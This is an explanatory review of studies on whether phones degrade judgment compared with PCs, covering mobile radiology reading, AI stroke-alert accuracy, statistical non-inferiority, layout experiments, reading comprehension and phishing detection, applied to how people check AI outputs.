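*Usability of Mobile Solutions Intended for Diagnostic Images* (Kufel, Bargieł and colleagues, 2022) reviewed seven studies of mobile image viewers. In one, two radiologists read knee MRI scans from 50 patients, and their readings were compared with the damage surgeons later saw when they operated. Reading a scan took about 4 minutes longer on an iPhone 3GS than on a workstation. The radiologists found 77% of tears in the outer meniscus (a pad of cartilage in the knee) on the phone and 82% on the workstation. When the joint's cartilage lining was undamaged, they correctly said so 74% of the time on the phone and 84% on the workstation.

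Reading scans for blood clots in the lungs also took longer on a phone. Diagnostic Imaging's *Mobile devices fare well in image display tests, but still face hurdles* describes a test with 20 scans in which reading took an average of 10.4 minutes on an iPhone and 5.8 minutes on a workstation, although the readings agreed very well. For simpler tasks, the difference was smaller or the mobile device was faster. Komatsu and colleagues found that the neurologists were significantly slower on the phone, but by less than a minute for 98% of patients. In another study that Kufel and colleagues review, orthopedic staff measured leg X-rays about a minute faster with a purpose-built tablet app than with the standard workstation software.

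The delays matter for AI checking because someone checking an AI's answer on a phone can stop early, whereas a radiologist in a study will usually finish reading the scan even if it takes twice as long.

Measurements also differed slightly on phones. In a study of 15 CT scans in the same review, three radiologists using an iPhone 3G identified all nine emergencies involving the aorta, the body's main artery. But they measured the diseased sections at 42.4 mm on average, compared with 40.2 mm on the workstation. Healthy sections measured 25.6 mm on the phone and 24.5 mm on the workstation, a statistically significant difference. A millimeter or two rarely changes whether a doctor recognizes an emergency, but it could matter when a doctor checks a diameter that an AI system has reported, particularly if treatment depends on a cutoff.

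The worst result for a handheld came from an early test of the first iPad. In *Evaluation of Touchscreen Tablet Computers for Rapid Mobile Emergency Computed Tomography* (Fascia, Shah and Dunn, 2011), ten radiologists read ten emergency CT scans on the tablet and then on their usual workstations. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *iPad offers value in mobile emergency CT reading*, they made somewhat more errors on the tablet overall, but not significantly more. On scans for blood clots in the lungs, however, the rate of major errors was 27%, which Fascia called unacceptable. The ten scans covered many parts of the body, so this figure is based on very few cases. The radiologists seemed to recognize the problem, as they were confident enough to issue a formal report for only 20% of the blood clot readings.

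Small, low-contrast abnormalities appear to be most at risk of being missed on mobile devices. In a test described by Kufel and colleagues, eight radiologists looked for lung nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of cancer, on 30 chest X-rays. They scored similarly on an iPad and an LCD monitor when deciding whether an image contained a nodule (0.76 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect), but the gap was wider when the score also reflected whether they marked the right place (0.66 and 0.74). Five other radiologists screened chest X-rays for tuberculosis about as consistently on an iPad as on a monitor, but the researchers warned that this might not hold for lung diseases with small, barely visible signs.

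Ordinary desktop monitors can have the same weakness. In an experiment by Krupinski, cited by Can and colleagues, radiologists detected lung nodules on 50 chest X-rays significantly more accurately with a medical display than with a high-quality consumer one. The European Society of Radiology considers mobile screens unsuitable for the first reading of X-rays and mammograms. Its *ESR paper on the proper use of mobile devices in radiology* accepts that doctors can read CT scans on good tablets, but advises against using them for a first reading because of reflections, uncontrolled lighting and fingerprints on the glass.

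Missing information can cause errors on any screen. In Cork, general radiologists read brain CT scans on an iPad, and 93% of their readings agreed with neuroradiologists' final readings on a conventional display. The researchers attributed the disagreements mainly to a lack of clinical information and earlier scans, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *iPad may be able to support emergency brain CT interpretation*. A person checking an AI summary on a phone can face a similar problem if the app doesn't show the source documents.

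Caglar and Serin (2026), in *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy*, tested only desktop monitors, but in a bright emergency department (about 500 lux) instead of a dark room. Five emergency physicians read 150 images on a standard monitor, a better consumer monitor and a medical display. Their majority answer was correct for 98.7% of the images on the standard monitor and all of them on the other two. The physicians found diagnosis much easier on the better displays. For CT scans, they rated ease of diagnosis at 7.6 out of 10 on the standard monitor and 9.8 on the medical display, although the majority answer was correct for every CT scan on both. The images were so easy that a better display had little room to improve accuracy. The ratings also suggest that people can find a screen unpleasant to use well before it causes many errors.

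### Why "no significant difference" does not show equivalence

Most of these researchers found no significant difference between devices. Their data were compatible with equal performance, but may also be compatible with a serious loss of performance on the handheld, especially when there are few abnormal cases.

Suppose a doctor using a phone detects 45 of 50 abnormal cases. The detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 79% to 96%. If the doctor would detect 95% on a workstation, the phone could be causing 16 extra misses per 100 abnormal cases, or none. A perfect score can be just as uninformative. In the study by Brehm and colleagues, both doctors found all 5 bleeds, but the interval for that result runs from 48% to 100%.

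When a doctor reads the same cases on both devices, the evidence about the difference comes from the cases they detect on only one of them. If b is the number detected only on the workstation, c the number detected only on the phone and n the total number of abnormal cases, the loss on the phone is:

Loss = (b − c)/n

The approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, where:

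Standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n

The table applies these formulas to two imaginary studies with the same detection rates.

| | 50 abnormal cases | 500 abnormal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Detected on both devices | 43 | 430 |
| Detected only on the workstation | 4 | 40 |
| Detected only on the phone | 2 | 20 |
| Detected on neither | 1 | 10 |
| Detection rate on the workstation | 94% | 94% |
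| Detection rate on the phone | 90% | 90% |
| Loss on the phone (95% interval) | 4 points (−5.5 to 13.5) | 4 points (1.0 to 7.0) |

The small study shows no significant difference because its interval includes zero, but it also can't rule out a loss of 13 points. The large study shows a significant loss but rules out a loss of more than about 7 points, so it is much better evidence that the phone is acceptable.

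Researchers decide in advance the largest loss they will tolerate, called the non-inferiority margin. They can call the phone non-inferior only if the whole interval lies below this margin. The large study passes with a margin of 10 points but not with 5, and the small study fails with both. Equivalence is a stricter claim because it also requires that the phone not be better by more than the margin.

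In *Ruling Out Brain CT Contraindications prior to Intravenous Thrombolysis*, Salazar, Useche and colleagues (2017) tested whether a tablet and a workstation were equivalent by looking for evidence against the hypothesis that they differed by at least 10 percentage points. Six doctors read brain CT scans from 121 patients on a 9.7-inch iPad Pro and on a workstation, at least five months apart and in dim light of about 20 lux. The devices met the 10-point standard for every type of finding. The doctors reported a dense artery in 29% of cases on the tablet and 24% on the workstation, a difference that was statistically significant but within the margin, as in the large imaginary study.

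Ten points is a wide margin for a finding that doctors reported in only about a quarter of cases. Salazar and colleagues also compared how often the doctors reported each finding, without checking whether they were right. If a doctor misses ten strokes on a tablet and wrongly reports ten others, the total doesn't change. *Mobile device for thrombolysis decisions for telestroke*, which also used 1,452 readings on a tablet and a workstation, shows how much readings of the same case can vary. Doctors agreed closely with their own earlier readings about bleeding (κ of 0.89) but only moderately about recent damage from blocked arteries (0.58), which is often faint on an ordinary CT scan.

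A later study by Salazar's team measured how accurately four neuroradiologists read CT scans from 188 patients on a phone (a Samsung Galaxy S8 Plus), a laptop and a workstation, for a total of 2,256 readings. Physics World's *Smartphones measure up for CT stroke assessment* (2019) reports that accuracy was equivalent within 10% for every type of finding, and within 5% for bleeding, dense middle cerebral arteries and recent damage in the area those arteries supply. This is the best evidence here that specialists can read urgent brain scans on a phone. The result may not extend to people with less training or to fainter abnormalities.

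### AI stroke alerts on phones

Hospitals now use AI software that analyzes brain scans as soon as they are ready and alerts a doctor to a possible stroke. *Revolutionizing Acute Stroke Care* (Haq, Derhab and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 such products authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 8 of which had mobile apps. Others send alerts by email or to a desktop program, or move the suspicious scan to the top of the radiologist's list. The fastest send an alert in less than 15 seconds.

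The alert tells the doctor that the software has flagged a possible bleed or blocked artery in a particular patient. Some phone apps for viewing scans can also display the AI's analysis. Brehm and colleagues show one with a map that marks the brain tissue the software classifies as already lost and the tissue that treatment might still save. The doctor then has to judge from the scan whether the software is right.

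The FDA authorized these products for triage and notification, which means putting urgent cases first. According to Haq and colleagues, all of them require an expert to review the results before making a final decision, while the usual reading of the scan continues in parallel. The FDA also limited the diagnostic use of early phone viewers that had no AI. Krupinski reports that doctors were to use two of these viewers, Mobile MIM and Resolution MD, only when they had no access to a workstation. Resolution MD was made by the company whose system Mitchell and colleagues tested.

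False alerts can be common even when the software is fairly accurate, because most of the patients scanned may not have the condition. The share of alerts that are correct is:

Correct alerts = Se·p/[Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)]

The share of AI alerts that are false depends partly on how many of the scanned patients have the condition. For ContaCT, a product that detects blocked large arteries, Haq and colleagues list a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. This means the software flags 87.8% of patients who have a blockage and correctly leaves 89.6% of those without one unflagged. If 100 of 1,000 scanned patients have a blockage, it will correctly flag about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 94 others, so more than half the alerts will be false. If 300 of the 1,000 have a blockage, only about 22% of the alerts will be false.

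Missed strokes are a different problem, because they produce no alert for the doctor to check. Rapid NCCT Stroke, which looks for blocked arteries on scans without contrast dye, detects only 63.5% of them, though it correctly leaves 95.1% of patients without a blockage unflagged. If 100 of 1,000 scanned patients have a blockage, about 37 of them will produce no alert. They make up only about 4% of patients without an alert, so a doctor who took the lack of an alert to mean no blockage would usually be right. But that doctor would miss more than a third of the blockages unless the usual reading of the scan revealed them.

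These accuracy figures describe the software alone. They do not show how often doctors reject false alerts, or whether they reject fewer on a phone than on a workstation. To find out, researchers would have to vary both the display and whether the AI finding was correct. None of the reader studies above varied both.

Those studies can't settle the question indirectly either. An experiment with mammograms showed that wrong AI suggestions can sway even experienced radiologists, and a doctor who reads well on a phone unaided may not resist such suggestions as well there as on a workstation. The false alarms in the study by Mitchell and colleagues show how this could happen. In one patient, the neuroradiologist thought an artery looked dense on the phone, but density measurements on the workstation showed almost no difference between the two sides. If AI software had wrongly flagged that artery,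 the phone image would have seemed to confirm the error, and the app had no tool to correct it.

The doctors in the reader studies also knew they were taking part in research and usually had as much time as they wanted. In practice, an alert can reach a doctor who is asleep or busy with another patient. A doctor who has learned that many alerts are false may also be more likely to reject them, including correct ones.

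A suitable study would need many more scans than most of the studies above used, because researchers can measure how well doctors catch AI errors only on scans the AI gets wrong. If the AI were wrong about 10% of 200 scans, each doctor would see only 20 errors. A doctor who caught 16 of them on a phone would have a detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%.

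## Laboratory experiments that separate the device from the layout

A phone's smaller screen and the shorter first pages of phone apps and websites could each lead to worse decisions. *Do Consumers Make Less Accurate Decisions When They Use Mobiles?* (Papismedov and Fink, 2019) tested a phone layout and a PC layout on both phones and PCs to separate the two effects. The evidence is indirect because participants were choosing hotels, not checking AI outputs. But the task shares an important feature with checking, which is that some of the information people needed was behind links.

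### Choosing a hotel on a phone or a PC

Engineering students at an Israeli university used a hotel-booking website that the researchers had built. Each student first divided 100 points among eight attributes, including price, distance from the city center and a cleanliness score, according to how much each mattered to them, and chose a preferred value for each attribute. They then picked one room from a set of 11, and another from a different set of 11.

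In the PC layout, the first page listed all eight attributes of every room. In the phone layout, it listed only price, distance and number of stars, and students had to open a room's page to see the other five. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a phone or a PC, and every student used both layouts, in random order.

The students' own preferences served as the answer key. For each student and room, the researchers calculated how far the room was from that student's ideal:

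D = Σ wᵢ·|xᵢ − pᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the number of points the student gave to attribute i, xᵢ is the room's value and pᵢ is the student's preferred value, with the differences converted to a common scale. The room with the lowest D is the best for that student. The error score was the number of rooms, from 0 to 10, that were better than the one the student chose. Someone choosing at random would miss five better rooms on average.

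Hidden information can lead people to choose the wrong option. Suppose a student choosing a room gives 40 points to price, 20 to distance and 40 to cleanliness. Room A differs from the student's ideal by 0.2 on price, 0.5 on distance and 2.0 on cleanliness. Room B differs by 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. Each room's total is found by multiplying each difference by its points and adding the results, and a lower total is better. On price and distance alone, room A looks much better, with a total of 18 against 50 for room B. With cleanliness included, room B is better, with a total of 62 against 98 for room A.

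| Average number of better rooms missed | Phone | PC |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (130 people), eight attributes on the first page | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| First experiment, three attributes on the first page | 2.59 | 2.49 |
| Second experiment (174 people), eight attributes on the first page | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Second experiment, three attributes on the first page | 3.36 | 2.89 |

In the first experiment, students missed better rooms about 25% more often with the phone layout, on both devices. The device had no significant effect, though the estimate is compatible with anything from about 13% fewer misses on phones to 19% more. Students did about as well with 88 values on a phone as with the same values on a monitor.

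The second experiment, with new participants, varied which three attributes the phone layout showed first. Half of the students first saw the three they had given the most points, and the other half first saw the three they had given the fewest. The layout effect was larger this time, at 1.43 extra misses on phones and 0.96 on PCs. The device effect was marginal, with about 12% more misses on phones (95% confidence interval from 2% fewer to 29% more).

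The averages suggest that the phone made things worse only when combined with the phone layout. This would make sense if opening and comparing many pages were harder on a small screen. But chance could easily produce a gap like the one between 3.36 and 2.89, and the researchers did not test this combination in their statistical model.

### Why the phone layout felt easier but led to worse choices

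Students reported less mental load with the phone layout than with the PC layout, even though they opened more pages. In the first experiment, they would have had to open all 11 room pages to see everything, and they opened about 1.2 more pages with the phone layout. Their load ratings were about 0.6 points lower on a 7-point scale, after adjustment for the number of pages opened.

The ratings reflect the effort of weighing the information people looked at. Someone who never sees a cleanliness score doesn't have to weigh it, so a decision can feel easier because something important is missing. In *On the Same Page?*, the journal version of the research, Fink and Papismedov (2023) explain the result as a trade-off between effort and accuracy. When each extra fact takes a tap to see, people settle for a choice that looks good enough on the facts they have.

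Students opened about 3.5 more room pages than with the PC layout when the first page showed the least relevant attributes, and about 1.2 more when it showed the most relevant ones. They also seemed to find the task easier with the relevant attributes, though this result was marginal.

The effect on accuracy was less clear. After adjustment for pages opened and reported load, the expected number of misses was about twice as high as with the PC layout when the least important attributes were on the first page, and about two-thirds higher when the most important ones were. The difference between those two increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that putting the most important attributes first improved people's choices.

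One likely reason is that even the right three attributes leave out a lot. A student who spread the 100 points evenly would find only 37.5 points' worth on the first page. A more relevant first page may also discourage people from looking further. In the second experiment, students with relevant attributes in view opened fewer pages, and each extra page opened was associated with about 5% fewer misses.

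The 2023 version presents the match between layout and preferences as a boundary condition, meaning that the harm from the phone layout depends on whether the first page suits the user. It also recommends letting phone users switch to a website's desktop view. Ben-Gurion University's *Practice abstract* for the paper says websites should be encouraged to offer this option, especially when decision quality matters a lot to users. In a statement from Ben-Gurion University about the earlier experiments, Fink accepts that the same information would be harder to view on a phone, but expects decisions to be more accurate.

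This advice suits a compact table better than a long document. A full-size table of 11 hotels is awkward on a phone, but users can still navigate it. A 20-page medical guideline in desktop view would bring back the tiny text and constant panning that phone layouts are meant to prevent.

The experiments have some weaknesses. A student might sensibly change their mind about the importance of breakfast after seeing real prices, and this would count as an error under the answer key. That would happen with both layouts, though, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them. The phone group also used their own phones while the PC group used the laboratory's computers, so the phone group's familiarity with their devices could have hidden a disadvantage of the smaller screen.

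### When people choose their own device

In the second hotel experiment, students who said they usually booked hotels on a phone missed about twice as many better rooms as the other students, after the researchers adjusted for the device and layout they used. In the first experiment, the same difference was much smaller and not significant. If the researchers had let students choose a device instead of assigning one, a difference in their habits could easily have looked like an effect of the phone.

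The gap that researchers observe between people who chose phones and people who chose PCs has two parts:

Observed gap = (phone choosers on phones − phone choosers on PCs) + (phone choosers on PCs − PC choosers on PCs)

Each term is an average score. The first bracket is the device effect for people who choose phones. The second is self-selection, the difference that would remain if everyone used a PC. Random assignment makes self-selection zero on average, and testing each person on both devices removes it by comparing people with themselves. Researchers who let people choose can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as age.

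Figl and Remus (2023), in *Thinking Fast and Thinking Slow*, ran all three kinds of experiment to test whether phones make people think less reflectively. A total of 823 students at a German-speaking university answered 18 questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one question, a runner passes the person in second place, and the students had to say what place the runner is now in. The correct answer is second, but many people think of first.

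The questionnaire appeared in the same narrow column on both devices, so PC users saw something like a phone page in the middle of a monitor. Each question fit on one screen without scrolling. The researchers also excluded people who had answered on a bus or train or while walking. The experiments therefore tested the effect of the phone itself, without most of the layouts and surroundings that usually come with it.

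| | Correct on phone | Correct on PC | Tempting wrong answer on phone | Tempting wrong answer on PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students chose their device (342) | 52.7% | 60.4% | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Researchers assigned the device at random (171) | 59.0% | 59.4% | 28.7% | 29.6% |
| Each student used both devices (310) | 59.2% | 59.5% | 28.7% | 28.4% |

The difference was significant only when students chose their device. In that experiment, the device accounted for 2.4% of the variation in correct answers, and 1.2% after the researchers adjusted for gender. The difference was no longer significant once they also adjusted for how intuitively students said they made decisions. Students who chose phones described themselves as more intuitive.

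These results fit the formula well. The observed gap was 7.6 percentage points, but students who used both devices scored only about 0.3 points lower on the phone. If the groups of students were similar, nearly all of the gap came from self-selection.

The most informative experiment had students use both devices. Its results imply a 95% confidence interval for the device effect from roughly 3 points worse on phones to 2 points better. The randomized experiment with 171 students is much less precise and could not rule out a loss of about 7 points. Random assignment doesn't fully prevent self-selection if people can decline to take part. The researchers invited 297 students to that experiment, and those who dislike answering questionnaires on a phone may have been less likely to respond when assigned to one.

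The one hint of a device effect came from an experiment in which students used both devices. When they gave a tempting wrong answer, they took about 39 seconds on average on the phone and 43 on the PC. The difference was significant in the main statistical model but not in a simpler comparison, and it did not appear in the other two experiments. Phones may make people slightly quicker to give an answer they would have given anyway.

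The test is a limited measure of checking because every question had a tempting wrong answer, which gave an advantage to students who habitually distrusted the obvious answer.

### What earlier comparisons of phones and PCs found

Figl and Remus also reviewed 79 earlier studies comparing devices. The most consistent finding was that people search for less information on phones. Online shoppers had shorter sessions and made fewer clicks, and people reading news on social media were less likely to follow links to related stories. In one study, phone users did worse when they had to search the web for answers to a quiz.

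Phone users also viewed and clicked on recommended products more often than PC users did, and some research found that they were more likely to choose the top search results. They may also be more likely to accept an AI answer without checking it, since the answer is a kind of recommendation and its sources take extra effort to reach. However, much of this evidence comes from records of people who chose their own device.

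Results for thinking and judgment were much less consistent. Some studies found lower scores on mental ability tests taken on phones, while others found no difference. Laboratory experiments were less likely to find a difference than tests people took wherever they liked. Tzur and Fink found that people did better on PCs only when the task was mentally demanding, for instance because the question was wordier. Figl and Remus used short riddles, and they acknowledge that longer material might have produced a larger difference.

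Evidence from surveys was mixed too. Phone users sometimes skipped more questions or gave up more often, but they did not reliably give lazier answers. They wrote shorter answers and reviews, but that may only mean that typing on a phone is tedious. The review also mentions that people engage more with false news on phones, though they may click on a story without believing it.

The review reports that users tended to overestimate how well they had performed on a phone, but performed better on a laptop. This suggests that people may not notice when a phone makes a task harder. Together with the low load ratings in the hotel experiments, it also means that people's sense of having checked carefully is a poor guide to whether they did.

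Very few of the earlier studies could separate the effects of the device from differences between the people who used it. Of the 63 research articles that Figl and Remus examined on this point, only 3 included both data from people who chose their device and an experiment that assigned devices at random.

The screen may still affect attention in ways that riddles don't measure. *Screen size matters* (Wadley, 2019) describes an experiment in which people watched video news on screens of different sizes. Changes in heart rate and sweating suggested that they paid less attention on smaller screens, even when the difference in size was modest. Heart rate and sweating are indirect signs of attention, though, and a video that fills more of the visual field might excite people without helping them understand it.

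### Reading and understanding on a phone

To compare an AI answer with its source, a person has to understand both. In *Reading on a smartphone affects sigh generation, brain activity, and comprehension* (2022), Honma, Masaoka and colleagues had 34 Japanese students read a passage from one novel on a smartphone and a passage from another on paper, then answer ten questions about each. The students scored significantly lower after reading on the phone, although reading time and viewing distance were about the same for both.

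The researchers also measured breathing and brain activity. Students sighed less while reading on the phone and had more activity in part of the front of the brain. The researchers suggest that sighing helps people recover from mental effort and that the phone suppressed it, possibly because of its blue light. This explanation is speculative because they didn't vary the light or the sighing, and they can't determine what caused what from a statistical model of how the measurements are related. The students also read with their torsos and arms secured, which is not how people normally use phones.

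Other research has found much smaller differences between screens and paper. Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues, in *Reading comprehension on handheld devices vs. on paper*, combined 49 studies and found slightly worse comprehension on handheld devices. The gap was about 0.11 standard deviations in studies that compared different people and 0.10 in studies that tested the same people on both. The result from Honma and colleagues works out at roughly 0.9 on the second measure, and an effect that large from 34 people needs replication.

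The meta-analysis covered only tablets and e-readers, not phones. The results behind its average also varied a lot. In studies that compared different people, university students did worse on handheld devices by about 0.23 standard deviations, while schoolchildren did about equally well on both. When the researchers put back two extreme results they had removed, the overall difference in those studies fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

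*Don't throw away your printed books*, an earlier meta-analysis by Delgado, Vargas and colleagues, covered research from 2000 to 2017, most of it on computers. According to Salmerón and colleagues, it found a larger disadvantage for screens when reading time was limited, which could matter to someone checking a dose in a hurry. But two more recent experiments with tablets found no such effect overall. In one of them, only children with weaker reading skills did worse on the tablet when rushed.

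Newer studies have not found larger effects. *An investigation of the effects of different text formats* found no significant difference in comprehension between paper and screens among middle school students. *Paper vs. screen* (Nibaudeau and Poirel, 2026) summarizes the research as showing a slight disadvantage for screens, mainly with long informational texts, time limits or scrolling.

Experiments that compare screens of different sizes are more useful than comparisons with paper, which can't show whether a phone is worse than a PC. The results of these experiments conflict. Singh and colleagues (2011) had Canadian adults read the privacy policies of ten popular websites and then fill in missing words. Participants did much worse with a phone-sized screen than with a desktop one. Sanchez and Goolsbee (2010) found that US students remembered fewer facts from texts of about 500 words on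 a phone-sized screen, and fewer still when larger letters forced them to scroll more.

Moran (2016) tested 276 people and found slightly better comprehension on phones than on computers. The advantage was smaller for longer and harder texts. Two experiments with students in Taiwan and Hong Kong found no difference between phones and tablets. In the Hong Kong experiment, students went back to earlier pages more often on the phone, so extra effort may have made up for the smaller screen.

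A Norwegian experiment separated screen size from the way readers moved through the text, much as Papismedov and Fink separated device from layout. The researchers randomly assigned 145 university students to read a text of about 1,500 words on a 6.5-inch phone or a 10.3-inch tablet, and either to scroll through it or to turn seven pages. Afterward, without looking at the text, the students had to write explanations of similarities and differences that it never stated directly, so they had to connect facts from different paragraphs.

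Students scored an average of 8.1 points out of 22 with the phone and 8.8 with the tablet, not a significant difference. The results are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for the phone to a disadvantage of about half a standard deviation. Those who turned pages scored 9.1 and those who scrolled scored 7.9, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Page-turners also went back to reread earlier text more often, about 3.5 times compared with 2.5. A fact may be easier to find again on a fixed page because its position stays the same, whereas scrolling moves it around the screen.

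Short lines can help some readers. Schneps, Thomson and colleagues (2013), in *Shorter Lines Facilitate Reading in Those Who Struggle*, tracked the eyes of high school students with dyslexia. The students read 27% faster on a small device, and their eyes jumped backward less than half as often, with no loss of comprehension. *E-Readers Are More Effective than Paper for Some with Dyslexia*, a later study from the same laboratory, reports that the experiment compared 26 students' reading on an iPod, with about two words per line, and on an iPad, with about 12. Schneps and colleagues suspect that short lines help by removing the crowded text to the left of the word being read.

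*Enhancing reading skills in at-risk students* (Caliari, 2025) found a similar benefit without using a phone. In Martinique, 120 struggling readers aged 9 to 15 read text printed normally and text printed in narrow columns to resemble a phone screen. With the narrow columns, they read 74 words per minute instead of 62 and made about half as many mistakes. Their comprehension scores also rose, though the study is inconsistent about whether the maximum score was 3 or 6. The pupils knew they were taking part in something new, which may have made them try harder.

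The benefit in both experiments probably comes from the layout, so a PC could provide it too. The benefit is in following a line of text, but narrow columns also make a passage taller, so someone comparing two distant facts has to scroll farther between them.

The surroundings may affect comprehension more than the screen does. *Distractions in digital reading*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that interruptions and background distractions lowered comprehension by about 0.6 standard deviations on paper and 0.75 on computers, a difference that was not significant. Both effects are several times larger than the average gap between handheld devices and paper. Laboratory experiments usually take place in quiet rooms, so people may read worse on phones in daily life than these experiments suggest, because of distractions rather than the screen.

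### Applying the results to AI answers and their sources

An AI answer with its evidence behind a link resembles the phone layout in the hotel experiments. The results suggest that many people will decide before seeing all the evidence and will find the decision easy. The same is probably true on a PC, because the reduced layout led to worse hotel choices there too. A desktop chatbot that puts its sources behind links loses much of the advantage of a large screen.

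An app could make an answer easier to check by showing the key evidence next to it, such as the sentence that gives the starting dose of labetalol. Choosing that evidence is harder than choosing which hotel attributes to show, because the students had told the website what mattered to them, while an AI app generally can't detect which of its claims is wrong. If the answer gives a later dose as the starting dose, the app may well show a sentence about the later dose, which would seem to confirm the error. The user would still need an easy way to see the surrounding text.

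Choosing a hotel room differs from checking an AI output in other ways. Everything on the website was true, and no AI had recommended a room. Students had to find the best room themselves, whereas a person checking an AI output decides whether to reject an answer they already have. The number of better rooms that students missed therefore can't be separated into sensitivity and criterion, so the experiments don't show whether hiding evidence also changes how readily people reject an answer.

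The riddles tested something closer to resisting a plausible wrong answer, and using a phone made almost no difference. Unlike the labetalol answer, each riddle contained everything needed to get it right. The result is good evidence that holding a phone doesn't make people careless about short, self-contained questions, but it provides little evidence about whether they will open a source or find the right line in it.

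The reading experiments are most relevant to that later step. The Norwegian students had to connect facts they could not see at the same time, as someone does when moving between an answer and its source on a phone. Their results suggest that fixed pages, or a link that jumps to the relevant passage, might help more than a somewhat larger screen. But the students were reading to learn from one accurate text and did not have to spot a contradiction between two texts.

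The hotel website would need only one major addition to test checking directly, an AI that sometimes recommended the best room for the student and sometimes a poor one. Each student's preferences already determine which room is best, so researchers could count how often students rejected good and bad recommendations with each combination of device and layout.

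## Spotting false news and phishing on phones and PCs

Like wrong AI answers, phishing emails and false news stories usually look normal, and readers have to find their own reason to doubt them. Phishers pose as trusted senders to get people to open a harmful link or give away personal details. Spotting phishing or false news is more like checking an AI output than booking a hotel is, but the evidence is still indirect because the participants had no AI output to check. In most of the experiments, phone users opened fewer suspicious links than PC users, but there is little evidence that they were better at recognizing which links were dangerous.

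### Faster reading on phones, more clicks on PCs

Mengqi Liao, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues ran two experiments in which people used their own devices outside a laboratory, with their usual notifications and distractions. According to New Atlas, they randomly assigned 116 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to use a phone or a PC. The workers looked at genuine emails, spam and misleading pictures. One picture showed a sign that seemed to offer free beer but, on a closer look, offered only free Wi-Fi. Phone users went through the material faster, but Liao reported few other differences between the two groups.

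In the second experiment, 241 university students looked at false news items and phishing emails. New Atlas mentions random assignment only for the first experiment. The Association of American Universities' *Slow the Scroll* (2024) says the researchers asked students to use a phone or a PC, but doesn't say how they decided who used which. Self-selection is therefore harder to rule out than in the first experiment.

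Students on phones tended to spend less time on the false news than those on PCs and reported paying less attention to it, but they did not find it significantly more credible. They also spent less time on the phishing emails, but reported about as much attention and suspicion as PC users. PC users were more likely to click on the malicious links, which Cheng Chen, one of the researchers, told Elon University was unexpected.

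People who used their phones habitually were less suspicious of the phishing emails, especially when they read them on a phone. The researchers found no such significant effect for false news. So the evidence that phone users are less vigilant about news is that they gave it less time and attention, not that they believed more of it.

### Avoiding risky links

In *Device and risk-avoidance behavior in the context of cybersecurity phishing attacks*, Ilany-Tzur and Fink (2025) also found that phone users were more cautious with links. They first analyzed a security monitoring company's records of 499,781 web requests from phones and PCs on 30 home networks during one week in 2020. Of these requests, 97.4% went to addresses rated safe. The odds that a request went to a safe address were 4.02 times as high for phones as for PCs. For example, if 95% of a PC's requests went to safe addresses, 98.7%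 of a phone's would at that ratio.

Self-selection could explain much of this gap. The gap also varied by household and was wider on networks with more devices. In addition, apps and web pages send many requests without anyone clicking. If phone apps mostly contact safe servers, phones will look safer even when their owners click just as carelessly.

To address self-selection, Ilany-Tzur and Fink randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to a phone or a PC in two experiments, and their website verified the device. In one experiment, 257 people identified or counted the objects in 12 pictures. In the other, 256 people decided whether pictures showed a cat or a dog. After the last picture, they saw an unrelated pop-up message with a request to click on a link.

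The messages had the same wording but different web addresses. The researchers had asked 30 other people to rate the risk of 20 such messages, and used the four addresses rated riskiest and the four rated safest. The table shows the odds of avoiding the link on a phone divided by the odds on a PC, so a ratio above 1 means that phone users avoided it more often.

| Odds ratio for avoiding the link (95% confidence interval) | Low-risk address | High-risk address |
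|---|---|---|
| Object pictures (257 people) | 2.67 (1.2 to 5.9) | 1.07 (0.5 to 2.3) |
| Cat or dog pictures (256 people) | 4.43 (1.5 to 12.9) | 2.0 (0.7 to 5.9) |

The two odds ratios that Ilany-Tzur and Fink emphasize, 2.67 and 4.43, apply only to the addresses that looked safer. For the riskier-looking ones, phone and PC users did not differ significantly in either experiment. The researchers also describe phone users as 2.67 and 4.43 times "more likely" to avoid the link, which overstates the result. If 60% of PC users avoided a link, an odds ratio of 2.67 would mean that 80% of phone users did. IT Brew's *Study* reports that phone users in the second experiment were 4.43 times more likely "to go phish," which sounds like the opposite finding.

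The pop-ups displayed the web address, and phone users' caution may depend on seeing where a link goes. *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023) compared links that show their address with masked links, which hide it behind other text. Phone and computer users were equally likely to click on phishing links with a visible address, but phone users were more likely to click on masked ones. Computer users can reveal a hidden address by hovering over the link, while phone users have to use a less familiar method.

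### Refusing a link is not the same as judging it correctly

Someone who never opens links will never fall for a phishing link but will also miss every genuine message that requires a click. In signal detection theory, this person has an extreme criterion and no sensitivity. Students in Liao and colleagues' second experiment saw phishing emails and false news, so their lower click rate on phones could reflect better judgment or just a general reluctance to click.

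Ilany-Tzur and Fink used both safer-looking and riskier-looking addresses, so their results allow a rough estimate of each measure. Let H be the share of high-risk links that people avoided and F the share of low-risk links they avoided. The statistical model gives differences in log odds, and dividing these by about 1.7 puts them on roughly the same scale as z:

d′ ≈ [ln(H/(1 − H)) − ln(F/(1 − F))]/1.7

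Change in c ≈ −½[ln(OR for low-risk links) + ln(OR for high-risk links)]/1.7

OR is the odds ratio from the table above. A negative change in c means that phone users were readier to refuse a link.

| | d′ on PC | d′ on phone | Change in c on phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object pictures | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Cat or dog pictures | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Neither group was good at telling the addresses apart. The negative d′ values would mean that phone users avoided the safer-looking links slightly more often than the riskier-looking ones, which is probably chance. With the two experiments combined, c was about 0.4 lower on phones (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.7 lower), so phone users were clearly more inclined to refuse links. They may also have been worse at telling the addresses apart, since sensitivity (d′) was about 0.5 lower on phones, but the interval runs from a loss of 1.0 to no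 loss.

The low-risk addresses in these estimates were only ones that looked less risky to 30 people, and refusing any link in a strange pop-up is sensible. Each participant also saw only one message, so the figures describe groups rather than individuals.

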